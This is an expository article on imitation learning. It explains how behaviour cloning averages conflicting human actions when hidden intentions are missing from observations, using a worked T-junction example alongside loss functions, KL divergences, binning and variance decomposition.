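# How imitation learning averages conflicting human actions, and how hidden intentions appear as training noise

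## What a machine learns from when it copies people

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of people doing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and other machines whose work is easier to show than to describe. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a numerical score for good behaviour is hard to design, and that learning by trial and error on a real robot can be costly or unsafe. But imitation learning has trouble whenever people act on something the recording leaves out. Two people in situations that look identical to the machine may do quite different things, each for a good reason, and the data then contain contradictory actions for what looks like the same situation.

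An *observation* is what the learner receives at one moment, such as a camera image. It may omit things the person knew. An *action* is what the person did at that moment. A *policy* is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes an observation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. In the driving experiments in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017), the observation was a camera image of 200 by 88 pixels, plus the car's speed where a reliable reading existed. The action was two numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering, which ran from -1 (full left) to +1 (full right).

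*Behaviour cloning* is the most direct way to get a policy out of such recordings. It is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs, with the person's action in the place of the label. Training adjusts the network F to

minimise Σ ℓ(F(o_i), a_i)

where o_i and a_i are the observation and the action in the i-th recorded pair, and ℓ is the loss function, a measure of how far the network's output lies from what the person did. Squared distance is a common choice. Policies that output probabilities use a different loss, which falls as the probability of the recorded action rises. Either way, the sum contains no term for collisions or for reaching the destination. It measures agreement with the person, pair by pair.

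Imitation learning is an old, simple method that is still heavily used. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes modern large-scale robot control as relying mainly on behaviour cloning and imitation learning.

### Cutting the recording into single steps

A demonstration starts out in order: o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2 and so on until the task ends. Behaviour cloning in its simplest form throws the order away. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, call this step flattening: every recording breaks up into separate pairs of one observation and one action, and the policy learns from the pairs. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, write the distribution that results as an average over time,

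p(o, a) = (1/T) Σ_t P(o_t = o, a_t = a)

with T the number of steps in a demonstration. There is no t on the left-hand side. A pair from the start of a drive and a pair from the end go into the same heap, and nothing ties a pair to the one before it.

Suppose a driver plans to turn left. She drifts towards the left of her lane, slows down, and a few seconds later turns the wheel. When the recording is cut into training pairs, the pair from the junction contains only one image and one steering angle. The drift was a clue to her plan, but it is now in other pairs that have no link to this one. Her destination was never recorded. An engineer can restore the order by also giving the policy earlier observations, which may recover the clue but can't recover a destination that left no trace in her driving.

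Some datasets contain more information than this. Gammelli and colleagues allow each recording to include a context, such as a description of the task. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define behaviour cloning with the history and the task among the policy's inputs. How much stays hidden from the policy therefore depends on what people chose to record and give it as input.

There is good evidence that people's actions depend on more than the present image. Lazzati and colleagues measured how well older images predict a person's current action in Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Images up to 18 steps old predicted the action better than the current image did, and the best predictor was about ten steps old. If people had acted on the current image alone, it would have carried at least as much information about the action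 as any earlier one. This is firm evidence that order matters but weaker evidence about plans, since slow reactions would produce the same pattern. Lazzati and colleagues themselves refer to delays in human behaviour.

An experiment by Park and Levine bears more directly on the plan. They replaced the human demonstrator with a program that draws a plan at random (where to grip an object, from which angle, how fast to move) and then follows it along a smooth curve. The program can produce unlimited demonstrations, so a shortage of data can't explain any failures. On two tasks, a policy that picked a single action from each observation failed almost completely. Another policy did far better. It predicted 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, and carried them all out before taking a new observation. Engineers call such a short sequence an *action chunk*.

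Park and Levine then altered the demonstrator to draw a new plan at every step, so there was no lasting plan for the cutting to destroy. The gap between the two policies narrowed but did not close. The lost plan therefore seems to cause part of the gap, and errors that build up from step to step probably cause the rest.

### When the observation does not settle the action

Minimising the sum makes sense under an assumption that Codevilla and colleagues state outright: the observation fully explains what the person did. In symbols,

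a = E(o)

where E is a function, so that the same observation always leads to the same action. If that is true, a flexible enough network will come to match E given enough data. Staying in a lane is close to being such a task. The image shows the road bending left, and practically every driver steers left.

At an intersection the assumption breaks down. Codevilla and colleagues replace it with

a = E(o, h)

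where h stands for the driver's internal state, which can include intentions, goals and prior knowledge. The part of h that matters most here is the *hidden intention*: the person's goal, plan or reason, which affects the action and is missing from the observation. Put the new expression into the training sum and the difficulty is plain to see:

minimise Σ ℓ(F(o_i), E(o_i, h_i))

The target varies with h, which the network's input does not contain. Neither a larger network nor more recordings of the same kind will help, because no function of o alone can follow changes in h.

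Codevilla and colleagues object to treating the leftover variation as chance and training the policy to reproduce it, because this misses the causes of the behaviour. A car trained this way might take every corner cleanly but choose its turns at random, and its passenger could not tell it where to go. They instead give the network a command such as "turn left" along with the image.

The same problem arises outside driving. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that one person picks up by the handle and another by the rim; a grasp halfway between the two may fail to hold the cup. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes an object that a robot can approach from either side, where the average of the two approaches is a bad path between them. Datres and colleagues name three sources of such *conflicting actions*: experts with different styles, choices that are equally good, and factors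 absent from the observation. Only the last fits the idea of a hidden intention neatly, since someone who takes a cup by the rim may do so only out of habit. But the learner cannot tell these sources apart. In each case, the actions that follow one observation fall into separate clusters, which researchers call *modes*, and data with several modes are *multimodal*.

### Pomerleau's fork

The problem turned up early. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built a small network to steer the university's test vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van, along a road. His paper *ALVINN* describes how the network took in a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder. Its output was a row of 45 units, each representing a direction of travel, from sharp left to sharp right. The network learned to produce a "hill" of activation centred on the correct direction, and the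 van followed the most active unit. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

Pomerleau reports that at a fork, the network could output two "widely discrepant" directions, one for each branch, and the steering then often oscillated between them. He does not spell out the mechanism, but the design suggests that when two hills in the output are nearly equal in height, a slight change from one image to the next is enough to move the highest point from one branch to the other and back. Both hills were valid, since both branches were road, but the network had no input indicating where the van was supposed to go. Pomerleau hoped to add a map in later versions.

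Pomerleau trained this version of the network on 1,200 artificial road images rather than a person's driving, so the fork is not a case of drivers disagreeing. The correct answer for each image was the curve that would bring the van back to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reports that a later version learned by watching a human driver for under five minutes. The fork shows only that when the destination is missing, one image can support two incompatible answers, and a machine that switches between them follows neither road. Both answers could be seen in the network's row of 45 output units, but a network that outputs a single steering number can represent only one.

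### The T-junction

In a made-up example, a road ends at a T-junction with a wall straight ahead. The training data contain records of one hundred drivers who reached this junction, all with the same camera image. Sixty steer full left (-1) because their destinations are to the left, and forty steer full right (+1) because theirs are to the right. Nobody steers straight (0), because the car would hit the wall.

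All one hundred drive correctly. If h is the side the destination is on, then E(o, left) = -1 and E(o, right) = +1, with no noise. Without h, no function E(o) fits the data, because a function cannot return both -1 and +1 for the same image. The output of a policy that returns one steering number depends on the loss. Under squared error, it is a blend of the two turns, close to the one course that every driver avoided. Liu's *Imitation Learning*, a set of notes on a Stanford course, gives almost the same example, in which left and right turns average into driving straight on.

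The 60–40 split reflects where these drivers happened to be going, not which turn is better. With ten thousand recordings instead of one hundred, an engineer would know the split more precisely but still could not tell from the image which way the next driver wants to go. To the learner, this variation in the actions is indistinguishable from noise because the observation does not explain it.

In real driving data, no two images match exactly, steering angles vary continuously, and some drivers make mistakes. The example leaves out these complications so that any error in the trained policy must come from the missing destination.

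It also leaves out *covariate shift*, the failure of behaviour cloning that textbooks discuss most. Small errors carry the machine into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. A standard remedy is to let the trained policy drive, ask an expert for the right action in the situations it gets into, and train again with the answers. This does not resolve the conflict at the T-junction, because the data already contain that situation a hundred times, and an expert looking at the image would have to ask where the car was going.

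### Inferring what the person wants

Copying actions is one of two main approaches to imitation. The other, *inverse reinforcement learning*, uses the recordings to infer a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants by giving a numerical value to each state or action, and then finds a policy that scores well on it. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two with a driver crossing a city as fast as possible. Behaviour cloning copies the driver's right turn at a particular intersection and may fail at an intersection the driver never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what the driver's routes have in common, such as high speed limits or few stop signs, and can apply it to new streets. But the missing destination does as much harm to this method. If one reward function has to account for all one hundred drivers at the T-junction, it will probably give the two turns nearly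 equal values, with the left slightly higher, though none of the drivers had that preference. Gammelli and colleagues point out that even a single driver's recordings usually fit many reward functions. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans trace the difficulty to machine learning itself, which is good at predicting signals it can observe but much less useful for finding the correct values of things it can't. Preferences and beliefs can't be observed, so a model can predict a driver's turns very well and still be wrong about why the driver makes them.

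## Calculating what each loss function learns from conflicting actions

All one hundred drivers at the T-junction see the same image, so a policy that returns one steering value per image must return the same value, x, for all of them. Sixty drivers steered full left (-1) and forty steered full right (+1). Training looks for the x with the lowest average loss, and which x that is depends on the loss function. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulated volatile asset price to show that the choice of loss can also change which forecaster scores better. A statistician who knew how the prices were generated predicted their mean each day, while a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The pessimist did worse on squared error (7.61 against 5.07) but slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97).

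### Mean and median

Under squared error, the average loss at the junction is

0.6(x + 1)² + 0.4(x - 1)² = x² + 0.4x + 1

Its slope, 2x + 0.4, is zero at x = -0.2, which is the mean of the recorded values. The car drifts slightly to the left and hits the wall.

| Steering value | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| -1 (full left) | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| -0.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
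| 0 (straight on) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +1 (full right) | 2.40 | 1.20 |

A correct left turn has a much higher squared error than a crash because it is 2 away from each of the forty drivers' right turns, which gives a squared error of 4 for each.

This holds for any data. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, splits the average squared error at an observation into

(x - m)² + v

where m is the mean of the actions recorded there and v is their variance. Training can change only x, so the best it can do is x = m. The variance, here 0.96, remains as error however good the network is. Bishop's warning is that an average of several correct values need not be a correct value.

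Absolute error leads to a different answer. For any x between the two turns, the average loss is

0.6(x + 1) + 0.4(1 - x) = 1 + 0.2x

which is lowest at x = -1. Moving x a little to the left brings it closer to sixty drivers and takes it further from forty, so the move always pays. The result is the median, and with two clusters it works like a majority vote. The car turns left properly and never turns right.

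With an even split, the loss is 1 for every x from -1 to +1. Steering into the wall then gives the same loss as turning, and the network's output depends on arbitrary factors such as its starting weights. An uneven split can also cause problems. If the share of left turns falls gradually from 60% to 40% across a series of similar-looking junctions, the best output jumps from -1 to +1 when the share crosses 50%. A network's output normally changes continuously with its input, so it will produce values in between for some images.

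The median action can also differ from the most frequent one. At a crossroads where 45 drivers turn left, 10 go straight on and 45 turn right, the median action is to go straight on.

Engineers often use a compromise called the Huber loss, which is squared for errors below a threshold and linear above it. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) extends it to a wider family of losses. At the T-junction, a threshold of 1 gives a best output of about -0.33, and a threshold of 0.5 gives about -0.67. As the threshold shrinks, the output moves from the mean towards the median, and most of the values in between steer into the wall.

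### Frequencies and the most frequent action

A policy can avoid blending the two turns if it treats them as separate labels. It then outputs a probability p for left and 1 - p for right. Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action:

-0.6 log p - 0.4 log(1 - p)

The slope is zero where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 - p), which gives p = 0.6, so the policy learns the frequencies in the data. An overconfident policy with p = 0.99 has a loss of 1.85, compared with 0.67 at p = 0.6, because it gives almost no probability to the forty right turns.

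The engineer still has to turn the two probabilities into one action. Bishop notes that choosing the likeliest class gives the fewest wrong answers. At the junction, the car would therefore always turn left, even though the network gives the right turn a probability of 0.4. The same would happen with a 51 to 49 split. Choosing the turn at random, using the learned probabilities, preserves some right turns, but it matches the next driver's destination only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), against 60% for always turning left. Both methods keep the car off the wall, but neither reliably turns right when a passenger needs to go that way.

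It is difficult to train a network to directly output the most frequent value of a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. The loss could be 1 for any miss larger than some tolerance and 0 otherwise, but it would then be flat almost everywhere, and training by small adjustments would have no slope to follow. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) also proves that no loss function has the exact mode, or most frequent value, as its best single prediction for every continuous distribution, even among distributions with only one peak. An engineer who wants the most frequent action therefore has to estimate the distribution first or settle for an approximation.

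### Squared error as a bell curve

Squared error looks like a neutral measure of distance, but it corresponds to a specific assumption about people. Suppose the policy outputs a Gaussian, a bell curve over steering values with centre μ and width σ (its standard deviation). Minus the logarithm of the density at a recorded action a is

(a - μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant

If σ is fixed, only the squared distance can change, so the μ with the smallest squared error also makes the recorded actions most probable. Training on squared error is therefore *maximum likelihood* for a policy whose actions scatter in a bell curve of fixed width around one centre.

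Liu uses this to explain why a bigger network does not help. Even if a network computes very complicated features of an image, its output distribution may still allow only one peak. In *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) trained a policy with squared error on two hundred demonstrations of a point moving around a block, some to the left and some to the right. The policy learned to output an action of zero.

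Letting the network learn the width as well leaves the bell curve's centre at -0.2, a steering value that nobody chose. Bishop shows that the best σ² equals the squared error that remains after training, which is 0.96 at the T-junction, so σ is about 0.98. The curve is now very wide but still highest at its centre, with a density of 0.41 at -0.2, 0.29 at -1 and 0.19 at +1. If the car draws its steering from this curve, about 38% of draws fall between -0.5 and +0.5. Nearly a third fall outside the steering range, and the car's physical limits turn those into full left or full right, which accidentally produces almost all of the correct turns.

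*RT-1* (2022) tests a robot-control model with a Gaussian output in place of its usual one and notes that the Gaussian captures only a single mode. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) likewise calls a learned width a partial remedy, since the centre is still the average.

Bishop notes that least squares cannot distinguish a bell curve from any other distribution with the same mean and variance, so it cannot separate hidden intentions from noise. One hundred drivers who all meant to steer -0.2 but had extremely unsteady hands would produce the same μ, σ and final loss as the sixty and forty who turned correctly.

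### Covering every mode or settling on one

Why does maximum likelihood put the bell curve between the turns, when it could put a narrow one on the left turn and get sixty drivers right? The answer lies in how it measures the mismatch between people and policy. Write p(a) for the share of people who take action a, and π(a) for the policy's probability of taking it. With unlimited data, as Datres and colleagues set out, minimising the behaviour cloning loss amounts to minimising the *forward KL divergence*,

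KL(p‖π) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / π(a)]

Each term in the sum is weighted by p(a). If people sometimes take an action, the sum grows without limit as the policy's probability for that action approaches zero. An action that people never take has weight zero, so it adds nothing directly, however often the policy takes it. It can raise the sum only by using up probability the policy could have placed on other actions.

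*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) isolates this effect in a small problem. An expert chooses a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. The learner may use only three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that picks a and b with a small probability each and otherwise picks c. Suppose that small probability is 0.01. Always picking a or always picking b gives infinite forward KL, because each policy rules out an action the expert takes. The mixture has a forward KL of log(0.5/0.01), about 3.9. Maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL, so it selects the mixture, which picks c 98% of the time even though the expert never does.

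Swapping the two distributions gives the *reverse KL divergence*,

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / p(a)]

Now the weights come from the policy. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, points out that an action the policy never takes therefore contributes exactly zero, even if people take it often. Always picking a gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69, while the mixture gives an infinite loss because it picks c. Ke and colleagues confirmed this contrast by checking every available policy, both in this example and in a three-by-three grid with a bad square in the middle.

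Researchers call forward KL *mode-covering*, or *mean-seeking* when the policy is a Gaussian, and reverse KL *mode-seeking*. The difference matters only when the policy is too simple for the data. At the T-junction, a policy that turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4 brings both divergences to zero. A single Gaussian cannot bring either to zero. According to *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019), it matches the overall mean and variance under forward KL and fits one local mode under reverse KL. If the two turns form narrow, well-separated humps, reverse KL is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, when the Gaussian fits the left hump and log(1/0.4), or 0.92, when it fits the right. Left is better, but a policy that starts near the right turn may stay there because every small step away increases the divergence. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*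 (2025) associates supervised fine-tuning with forward KL and reinforcement learning with reverse KL.

Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, compared a mode-seeking method with ordinary cloning, using a Gaussian policy for the cloning. Their method trains a second network to tell recorded actions from other actions, and trains the policy to produce actions that the network classes as recorded. In the simplest test, the data clustered around -1 and +1, and only actions near those values earned a reward. Cloning predicted -0.07, which earns almost no reward. In a second test, an agent started in one corner of a square and had to reach either of the two neighbouring corners. Cloning scored 758 when trained on a thousand trajectories to one corner, and 779 when trained on a thousand to the other. When trained on both sets together, cloning scored 0.22 and the mode-seeking method scored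 758.

Mode-seeking training is harder to carry out because the reverse KL formula needs p(a) for whatever action the policy proposes, and a dataset contains only examples of what people did. Ke and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network and warn that the estimate may need exponentially many samples. In their larger simulations, they used demonstrations with only one mode and had to mix in some of the true reward to train reliably. The direct evidence from Ke and Hudson that mode-seeking resolves conflicting actions therefore comes from small problems.

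Whether settling on one mode is acceptable depends on why people acted differently. Ke and colleagues argue that copying any one mode is enough for many tasks. This is clearly true for a drone that can pass a tree on either side, but not for a taxi, because a mode-seeking policy at the T-junction turns left safely even when the passenger wants to go right.

### Dividing the range into bins

*Binning* extends the classification approach to continuous actions. An engineer scales each number in the action to a fixed range, usually -1 to +1, divides the range into equal intervals, or bins, and trains the network to predict which bin contains the recorded value. To act, the policy picks a bin and outputs its centre. Gao and colleagues report that RT-1 and two later robot models, RT-2 and OpenVLA, used 256 bins per number. Each bin is then about 0.008 wide, so rounding changes the steering value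 by at most 0.004. At the T-junction, the leftmost bin gets a probability of 0.6, the rightmost gets 0.4, and the 254 bins between them get none. Pomerleau's row of 45 steering units was an early, similar design.

The policy can easily lose this benefit at the last step if it outputs the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities, which is again about -0.2. The decoder in *SURE* (2026) computes such an average over 256 bins and is trained with absolute error on the result. Its best output is therefore a median, as it is for any policy trained with absolute error to output one number, so it cannot return both turns despite using bins.

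Binning has a more serious weakness when an action consists of several numbers, as most do. Suppose the sixty drivers who turn left go slowly because they have to cross a lane of traffic, while the forty who turn right go fast. A policy that predicts steering and speed independently will correctly learn that 60% of drivers turn left and 40% go fast. But if it draws the two numbers separately, 24% of its draws (0.6 × 0.4) will be fast left turns across the traffic, which no driver made.

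Choosing the most likely value of each number separately can also produce an action that nobody took. If 40 drivers at a crossroads turn left slowly, 30 turn right fast and 30 go straight on fast, the most likely steering is left and the most likely speed is fast, but no driver turned left fast. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on driving, lists this loss of coordination among the drawbacks of binning. Pearce and colleagues show the same problem in a simulated claw machine, where the policy picks a point in an image by its two coordinates. With separate bins for each coordinate, the policy sometimes picked points outside every toy.

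In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) call this problem *factorization error* and measure how much it hurts performance. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, a policy that chose each number independently from 512 bins succeeded in 27.1% of trials. Squared-error regression on the same underlying model succeeded in 38.8%, so combining incompatible choices did more damage than averaging them. Guidance, which sharpens each distribution by exaggerating the effect of the observation, raised the binned policy's success rate to 49.2%. A version that revised all the bin choices together over several passes reached 53.9%. Since the binned policies all used equally coarse bins, rounding cannot have been the main problem.

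In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a version of OpenVLA that predicted all its bins in one pass succeeded in 90.2% of trials on the simulated LIBERO tasks, and a version trained with absolute error on continuous actions succeeded in 95.3%. The paper attributes the gap to precision, but factorization error may account for part of it, because one-pass prediction also makes the bins independent.

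Giving each whole action its own bin would keep its numbers together, but a robot arm that takes seven numbers, with 256 bins for each, would need about 72 quadrillion bins. A model can avoid this by predicting the numbers in sequence, each one depending on those before it. This is slower because a typical action chunk takes hundreds of such predictions, according to *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026). Shafiullah and colleagues instead group the recorded actions into a limited number of clusters, so that each bin stands for a complete action, and add a learned correction for precision. They train the correction with squared error, so the model still averages actions within each cluster. Pearce and colleagues add that too few clusters can leave out an important action, and too many make learning difficult.

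### When the mean is the right action

On a gentle bend, a hundred drivers may all intend to steer 0.10 while their hands wobble around that value by about 0.05. The mean of their recorded actions is typically within 0.005 of the intended value. A policy that outputs this mean drives more smoothly than any of the drivers, while one that samples from the learned distribution reproduces the wobble. The mean, median and mode are equal for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, so the choice of loss hardly matters here.

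This holds only if the errors are symmetric. If 95 drivers steer 0.10 and five let the wheel slip to full right, the mean moves to 0.145 and the median stays at 0.10. Hudson and colleagues tested a severe case on a simulated hopping robot. When they added a hundred trajectories of random actions to two hundred from an expert, the score of ordinary cloning fell from 631 to 10, while the score of their mode-seeking method fell only from 622 to 527. The expert had only one intention, so careless data alone can make the mean useless.

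When demonstrations are consistent, a policy that predicts a single action can perform as well as a much more elaborate one. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, a policy trained with absolute error scored 95.3%, against 95.4% for a diffusion policy, which can represent several modes. Each task had one consistent strategy, and the policy received an instruction naming the task, so little of the demonstrators' intention was hidden. The paper cautions that absolute error may do badly when several different actions are valid.

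Averaging people's different actions does harm when each action is valid but the average is not. If some drivers cruise at 40 km/h and others at 50, the average does no harm, because 45 is also a good speed. Datres and colleagues mention the joint angles of a robot arm as the standard example of a harmful average. Suppose an arm with two links, each one metre long, reaches for a point one metre from its shoulder. Its elbow can bend up or down, and the two sets of joint angles are mirror images. Their average is a straight arm, which overshoots the point by a metre.

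A policy that averages badly at one observation can still complete the task. Shafiullah and colleagues trained a squared-error policy on a hundred simulated drives that went around a building in two different ways, and it reached the goal in 98% of trials. Small differences between the images near the start may have led the policy to one side, after which the data no longer conflicted.

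## Telling hidden intention from careless error

A regression policy's residuals are the differences between what people did and what the policy predicts. They reflect both a driver's shaky hands and the driver's choice of destination. Averaging usefully removes the shake, but it also removes the destination, so the car can steer between two routes and hit the wall that separates them.

### Splitting the variance

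If an engineer knew every driver's intention h, the *law of total variance* would separate the two exactly:

Var(a|o) = E[Var(a|o,h)|o] + Var(E[a|o,h]|o)

The left side is the variance of people's actions at one observation. E[Var(a|o,h)|o] is the variance among people with the same intention, averaged over the intentions. Var(E[a|o,h]|o) measures how far apart the average actions for different intentions are.

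Suppose the drivers at the T-junction have slightly unsteady hands, so that their steering scatters around -1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. (This ignores the fact that a wheel can't turn past full left.) Drivers with the same destination then have a variance of 0.1² = 0.01. The two group averages lie 0.8 and 1.2 away from the overall mean of -0.2, which contributes

0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 1.2² = 0.96

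The total is 0.97, and intention accounts for 99% of it.

Real datasets don't record the hidden intention h. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much of the variance comes from intention and how much from error. It uses a network that outputs several bell curves and a weight for each, and treats the curves as stand-ins for the intentions. This works if each curve captures one reason for acting. But the paper's network has ten curves and can use several of them to cover a broad scatter of actions that share one intention. The variance between those curves would then be mistaken for a difference in intention.

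Choi and colleagues interpret the variance between curves as the model's ignorance, which more data should reduce. When this variance was high, their car switched to a cautious rule-based controller, and on recorded traffic from US Highway 101 it drove more safely than the alternatives they tested. At the T-junction this interpretation is wrong, because the variance between curves would still be 0.96 after a million recordings. It is also hard to reconcile with their own example of a driver who can pass a car on either side, which they class as variation that more data cannot reduce. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) calls the same term ambiguity, which is a better name.

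### Why the loss stops falling

The split also explains what an engineer sees during training. Under squared error, an example with action a has the gradient 2(x - a), and training moves the output x in the opposite direction. At x = -0.2, ignoring the jitter, each left turn has a gradient of +1.6 and each right turn has one of -2.4. With sixty left turns and forty right turns, these gradients cancel, so the output stays where it is even though each example's gradient is large.

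Training usually works on small batches, in which the balance is rarely exact. A batch with seven left turns and three right turns has an average gradient of +0.4, which pushes the output left. A batch with five of each has an average gradient of -0.4, which pushes it right. The output therefore hovers around -0.2, and the loss levels off at about 0.97.

Too little data causes a different kind of error. A policy that has seen only n drivers will misjudge their mean slightly, and its expected loss on new drivers is

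0.97 × (1 + 1/n)

This is 1.07 for ten drivers, 0.98 for a hundred and 0.9701 for ten thousand. The part that shrinks as drivers are added is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and the part that remains is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. An engineer can tell them apart by training on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and checking whether the loss on unseen demonstrations is still falling.

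Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, a condition textbooks often leave out. If the policy also received the destination, its lowest possible loss at the T-junction would fall from 0.97 to 0.01.

### Where conflicting actions come from

Destinations are only one source of conflicting actions. The table lists the main sources and, for each, the information that would help predict the residual.

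| Source | Example | What helps to predict the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Destination or goal | A driver turns left to go home | The rest of the route |
| Style | One person holds a cup by the handle, another by the rim | The person's identity |
| Skill or build | A beginner moves slowly, a tall person reaches from higher up | The person's identity and experience |
| Information only the human had | An operator sees an object outside the camera's view | A wider recording |
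| Stage in a plan | A worker has already checked a part that looks untouched | Earlier actions |
| Pauses | An operator waits for delayed video to catch up | Earlier observations and actions |
| Mistakes | A hand slips | A correction shortly afterwards |

People vary greatly even in the order they do things. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Segmentation for Human-to-Robot Assembly Teleoperation* (2026) reports 36 different step sequences in 42 human demonstrations of assembling the same toy car. Two people looking at the same half-built car could easily reach for different parts.

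Personal habits show up in the data too. In *TRIP-Bag* (2026), people used two robot arms to split an egg, and each participant brought the arms together in a different area. But the area also shifted when one participant worked in several places, because the height and position of the equipment changed that person's posture. An apparent difference in habit between two people may therefore come from how their equipment was set up.

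Apparent carelessness may come partly from the equipment. *The Missing Touch* (2026) reports that operators' repeated attempts became more alike when the controls gave them detailed touch feedback. *HATS* (2026) compares pairs of human operators with a system in which software guides the assisting arm. The software reduced the spread of that arm's path by 10% to 54% over 20 repetitions of each of seven tasks. The paper attributes the human pairs' extra spread to unsteady movement and drifting coordination. Experience also matters. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices are typically slower and less stable than experts and make more errors.

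*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes the largest collection effort among these studies, with more than 200,000 hours of recordings. The team describes how an operator with delayed video notices an overshoot too late, waits, and then corrects it. Policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. Averaging probably explains the difference, since it cancels out jerks in random directions but not detours that people make in the same way.

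Some conflicts have no human cause. If two robots have different zero points for their joints, the same recorded joint angles describe two different poses, so the right action differs between them. In the Maniformer experiments, policies trained on a mix of such data succeeded in 66.7% of trials if some of the data matched the robot they ran on, and in 26.7% if none did.

### Testing for an intention

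The law of total variance holds for any variable, so an engineer can replace h with anything the dataset does contain. For a candidate z, such as the demonstrator's identity, the share of the variance that it explains is

Var(E[a|o,z]|o) / Var(a|o)

The engineer trains a second model to predict the residual from o and z, then compares it with a model that receives shuffled values of z. The comparison should use whole demonstrations that were not used to train either model, because neighbouring frames of one recording are so similar that a model could otherwise do well by recognising the recording.

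*Later actions* are the most informative candidate when the hidden intention is a destination. At the T-junction, the direction in which a car is travelling ten seconds later shows which way the driver meant to turn, and so explains 99% of the variance. Later actions also predict slips, but in the opposite direction, because a driver whose hand slips to the right soon steers back to the left. The engineer therefore has to check whether people continued or reversed what they had done. This check can still mistake an error for an intention, because a driver who misreads a sign may carry on for a kilometre before turning round. Later actions can also be used only for diagnosis, since a policy has to act before they happen.

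*Earlier actions* and images can reveal the stage of a plan, as when a drift to the left precedes a left turn. But they also predict the residual when people react slowly, so the evidence from Lazzati and colleagues for older images did not settle whether the cause was hidden intention or slow reaction. Long pauses are also ambiguous, because the recording shows no motion whether the operator is thinking or waiting for the video.

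*Identity* helps to detect style and skill, but it can mislead. Suppose ten people each drive through the T-junction ten times, and each always turns towards home. Identity then explains all of the 0.96, and an engineer might conclude that some people have a left-turning style. To tell style from destination, the engineer has to ask the same people to drive somewhere else. Asking one person to repeat one task with one stated goal also measures jitter directly, because the goal can no longer vary.

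Datres and colleagues derive a quantity that is positive only if the observation cannot identify the mode to within a chosen error rate. At the junction, a positive value would show that the observation isn't enough to tell which of the two turns will be taken, but not whether the choice depends on habit or destination, since both would give the same result.

The most convincing test is to record more information and see whether the conflict disappears. In one Maniformer experiment, the operator chose which arm to use from visual cues that the robot's recorded views did not show. A policy trained on these demonstrations picked the correct arm 50% of the time, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 100% with new demonstrations in which the operator made the robot look for the object first, so the recordings included the search. The operator's choices had looked random but contained no significant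 noise. Because the search movements made the demonstrations longer, a filter that favors short, direct paths might have discarded them.

### Treating ambiguity as a labelling error

Methods for noisy labels normally assume that each observation has one correct label and that any other label is a mistake. In *USN*, Yu, Han and Tsang (2024) apply this assumption to driving. They consider hiring amateurs to label road images as "continue", "left", "straight" or "right", and their illustration shows an amateur at an intersection wondering whether the answer is left or right. They attribute such errors to a lack of expertise, but an expert who saw only that image would also have to guess.

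One method relies on networks tending to learn common patterns before rare ones, so examples that still have a high loss are likely to have wrong labels. The method uses the network's calibration error to decide how many of these examples to select, and adds a corrective loss based on randomly chosen alternative actions.

At the T-junction, this selection rule would mistakenly pick out the drivers who meant to turn right. A policy that has learned the correct frequencies has a loss of 0.51 on each left turn and 0.92 on each right turn, so the forty right turns look like errors. If an engineer deleted them, the remaining data would be consistent but would contain no sign that anyone wanted to go right.

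Noise-resistant loss functions can have the same effect without deleting anything. Yu and colleagues compare their method with *generalised cross-entropy*, which replaces minus the logarithm of the probability p of the recorded action with

(1 - p^q) / q

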